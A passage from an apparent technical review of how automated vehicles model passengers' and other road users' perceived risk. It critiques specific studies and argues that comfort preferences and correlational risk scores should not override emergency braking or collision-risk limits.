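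The main improvement over earlier driver models is that one rule covers situations that used to need separate models. The study found a clear failure in overtaking, where the car did not return fully to its own lane. When the other lane is empty, the model treats both lanes as one wide road, so the car moves back only until the predicted risk is below the limit. The study did not measure whether the rule prevents crashes or whether passengers would feel safe.

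When driver and car share the steering, keeping risk below a limit interferes less with the driver than always minimising it. A system that always minimised risk would steer towards the centre of the lane even if the driver was happy to be slightly to one side, while a system with a limit would intervene only when the risk exceeded that limit.

However, a limit on perceived risk lets a car go faster wherever the road feels safe. Kolekar and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers sped up when the steering wheel guided them along the lane. They suggest that the guidance made drivers more certain of where the car would go, so the drivers could go faster before reaching their risk limit. An automated car with such a limit might also speed up on a straight road lined with power poles, where people tend to underestimate the risk.

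### A personal controller for lane changes

Bao and colleagues' controller penalises only departures from a planned path and a target speed. Its cost function has no risk term, although they describe the controller as minimising subjective risk. Risk is assessed earlier, when a random forest classifies a lane change as risky or not. This classifier was fairly accurate, with an F1 of 0.84 from the positions of surrounding vehicles, but it was trained on the average ratings of ten people, not on crashes.

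When the scene is risky, a "safety-focused" controller aims for 80 km/h. Otherwise, a personal controller aims for the researchers' estimate of each participant's preferred speed. For the two participants whose speed profiles they show, the estimates were 91 and 94 km/h.

The controllers must also keep at least 5 metres from other vehicles. At 80 km/h, a car covers that distance in less than a quarter of a second, so a controller could satisfy the limit while tailgating.

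Bao and colleagues simulated five lane changes and compared the predicted subjective risk under the two controllers with the predicted risk in the recorded drives. The personal controller lowered the risk or left it unchanged for most of the ten participants. The safety-focused controller was slower but raised the risk for seven. The researchers describe no new ratings of the simulated drives, so these results seem to come from models trained on the original ratings. The surrounding cars followed a driving model that never crashes, so the simulation is a poor test of safety.

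### Why a correlation can't steer a car

Bao and colleagues conclude that safety-focused driving in calm scenes can make people feel less safe. That is possible, since driving slower than the surrounding traffic can be unpleasant. But the drivers in the original recordings may have driven faster when the expressway was clear, and a model trained on those recordings could then associate low speed with risky traffic and predict more risk whenever the controller slowed down.

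In the formula that de Winter and colleagues fitted to photographs, each extra metre per second lowers predicted risk by 0.70 points out of 100, because people drive faster on open, orderly roads. If a planner treated this correlation as a cause, it would predict that speeding up from 36 to 54 km/h lowers the risk by 3.5 points, as much as removing one and a half pedestrians from the scene, even though the car's kinetic energy would more than double.

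De Winter and colleagues call it a paradox that higher speed usually means higher risk in any given situation, but lower risk when different situations are compared. They suggest that an automated car could slow down when perceived risk is high. With this formula, slowing down would raise the predicted risk, which could make the car slow down again. The negative sign for speed helps predict ratings, but it is wrong for planning because a planner can change the car's speed but not the road that made that speed appropriate.

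Yang and colleagues found that acceleration was significantly related to perceived risk (*p* = 0.0045) but speed was not (*p* = 0.092). They infer that reducing acceleration may lower perceived risk more effectively than reducing speed, while also making driving more efficient. This hypothesis is reasonable because people can feel acceleration directly, but the raters were watching video and couldn't feel it. Yang and colleagues also didn't vary the car's acceleration to see whether the ratings changed, and the two *p*-values don't show that acceleration has a larger effect than speed.

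The recorded drivers may also have braked hard mainly when a pedestrian stepped into the road. If so, a planner that braked more gently to lower the predicted risk score would put the pedestrian in more danger.

To avoid these errors, researchers need to change the driving while keeping the scene the same. Fuller's experiment did this for speed, and felt risk rose with it. The motorway events that He and colleagues used come close to this, because the researchers set the speeds and gaps. In the resulting network, higher speeds tended to increase predicted risk for a given safety margin, the opposite of the photograph result. PCAD, the formula by He, Happee and Wang, also gives higher scores at higher speeds.

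The simulator experiment by van Elburg and colleagues provides better evidence about control, because the same people experienced the same route in two driving styles. The dynamic style caused more discomfort, so changing how a car drives can change how comfortable people feel in it. But the experiment can't show whether reducing acceleration alone would be enough, because time to collision (TTC) with the pedestrian also fell faster and reached a lower value in the dynamic style.

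A car can also learn from drivers' corrections, because these are responses to what it has just done. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a system that adjusts its speed at particular places when drivers intervene. According to the paper, earlier studies usually measured how closely a personalised system copied someone's driving and did not ask that person to judge the result. The paper also notes that drivers may not want an automated car to drive as they do.

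### Hard braking and comfort

A passenger may feel most frightened during the correct manoeuvre. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the brakes act at once, braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in 12 metres. Braking at a gentler 3 m/s² would take 32 metres, so the car would hit the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. A planner that put too much weight on how braking feels to the passenger could choose the gentler braking and hit the pedestrian.

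Earlier action can often prevent this conflict. *Long Horizon Risk-Averse Motion Planning* (van der Ploeg, Smit and colleagues, 2022) includes risk fields in the planner's cost function so that the car reduces risk long before it needs an emergency manoeuvre, and demonstrates the planner in case studies of motorways and city streets. Some of van Elburg and colleagues' participants said that seeing the calm car brake in good time for the pedestrian increased their trust. In such cases, braking early can make a drive both safer and more comfortable. But no planner can act early on every hazard, so planners still need a rule for emergencies.

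One such rule keeps comfort settings separate from the car's physical limits. *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculates one stopping distance for comfortable braking and another for the hardest braking the car can manage. Engineers can adjust the comfort settings but not the physical limits. In the example, the pedestrian is too close for a comfortable stop but far enough away for a hard one, so the car should brake hard whatever the comfort setting.

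*RESPOND* (2025), a driving system based on a language model, applies a similar separation to personal preferences. A driver guides the system for 20 steps while seeing the risk in each direction and the action the system proposes. The system then reuses the driver's preferences only when its risk level is below 0.75, so that a preference for faster driving can't override a decision about a likely collision. This protection depends on a risk estimate based on Driver's Risk Field values. If the field misses a hazard, as Kolekar and colleagues' version can at junctions, the system may rate the situation as low-risk and follow the driver's preference.

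By contrast, *Drive My Way* (2026), a model that follows instructions about driving style, combines safety, efficiency and comfort in one weighted reward. Experts review the weights that the system generates for each instruction. This handles ordinary trade-offs well, but a weighted sum always lets a large enough gain in comfort offset a loss of safety. If a collision subtracts 100 points and a manoeuvre has a 1 per cent chance of causing one, the expected loss is 1 point, so a comfort gain of 2 points outweighs it. A separate limit on collision risk would prevent this.

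The most cautious design would let predictions of perceived risk slow the car or increase its distance from others, but never speed it up or reduce that distance. A separate system based on distance and closing speed, such as automatic emergency braking, could still brake hard. Errors in predicting perceived risk could then make a drive slow or jerky, but they couldn't cancel an emergency stop. Unnecessary braking would still carry some danger because another vehicle may be following closely.

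### The people outside the car

Most perceived-risk models consider only the person inside the ego vehicle. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Individualizable Risk Assessment Map for Planning Automated Vehicle Behaviors Respecting Perceived Safety*, instead estimate how much risk the ego vehicle imposes on each nearby driver. They argue that a manoeuvre that is physically safe can still frighten another driver into a dangerous reaction. Their map uses the formula

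risk = exp(−*d*²) / (1 + exp(−*c*))

Here *d* is the distance between the vehicles, scaled separately along and across the road. The closing term *c* is positive when the vehicles are approaching and negative when they are moving apart. When they are doing neither, *c* is zero and the risk is half that of a very fast approach. The scales can be adjusted to make the map larger for a more nervous driver or smaller for a more relaxed one.

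Park and colleagues simulated two styles of lane change, in five trials, among vehicles replayed from recordings of a US highway. The gentler lane change took 4.8 seconds and the sharper one took 2.5. On average, the car overlapped the other driver's high-risk zone by 3.1 per cent in the gentler lane change, compared with 32.5 per cent in the sharper one. However, the researchers had defined a "risk-respecting" lane change as one with an overlap below 10 per cent, so the low figure is partly a result of that definition.

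No driver rated either manoeuvre, and the researchers set the map's scales by hand. They treat a correlation of −0.87 with a form of time to collision as evidence that the map represents perceived safety. But the map's values and time to collision both depend on distance and closing speed, so they would probably correlate even if the map didn't match how safe drivers felt. Park and colleagues leave the design of a controller to future work.

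Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, built other road users' risk into a planner. In their example, an automated car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in. The automated car has tracked the other vehicle throughout and calculates a low risk, but the manoeuvre surprises the other driver. Road users can also face different levels of harm, since a collision between a car and a cyclist is far worse for the cyclist.

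The researchers compared three risk costs in 683 simulated scenarios: the automated car's own risk, the risk to others, and the average of the two. The planner using the average reduced the risk cost for every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent compared with a planner using only the car's own risk, but raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. The planner using only the risk to others performed worst overall because it put the automated car in much more danger.

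In one scenario, the planner that used only its own car's risk turned left before an approaching vehicle reached the junction, while the planner that used the average waited. Including other drivers' risk did not always make the car drive more cautiously. In merging traffic, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the researchers assumed that other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and joined behind the next vehicle when the researchers assumed more uncertainty.

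These results support counting risk to other people, but they don't measure how much risk those people would feel. The planner calculates expected collision severity, and the researchers chose how uncertain other drivers were about the automated car. The other vehicles also followed fixed paths, so they couldn't brake, swerve or give way. To test whether the argument holds for perceived risk, researchers could show the same manoeuvres from the other driver's seat and collect ratings. The driver behind might give a very different score to a cut-in that looks comfortable from the automated car.
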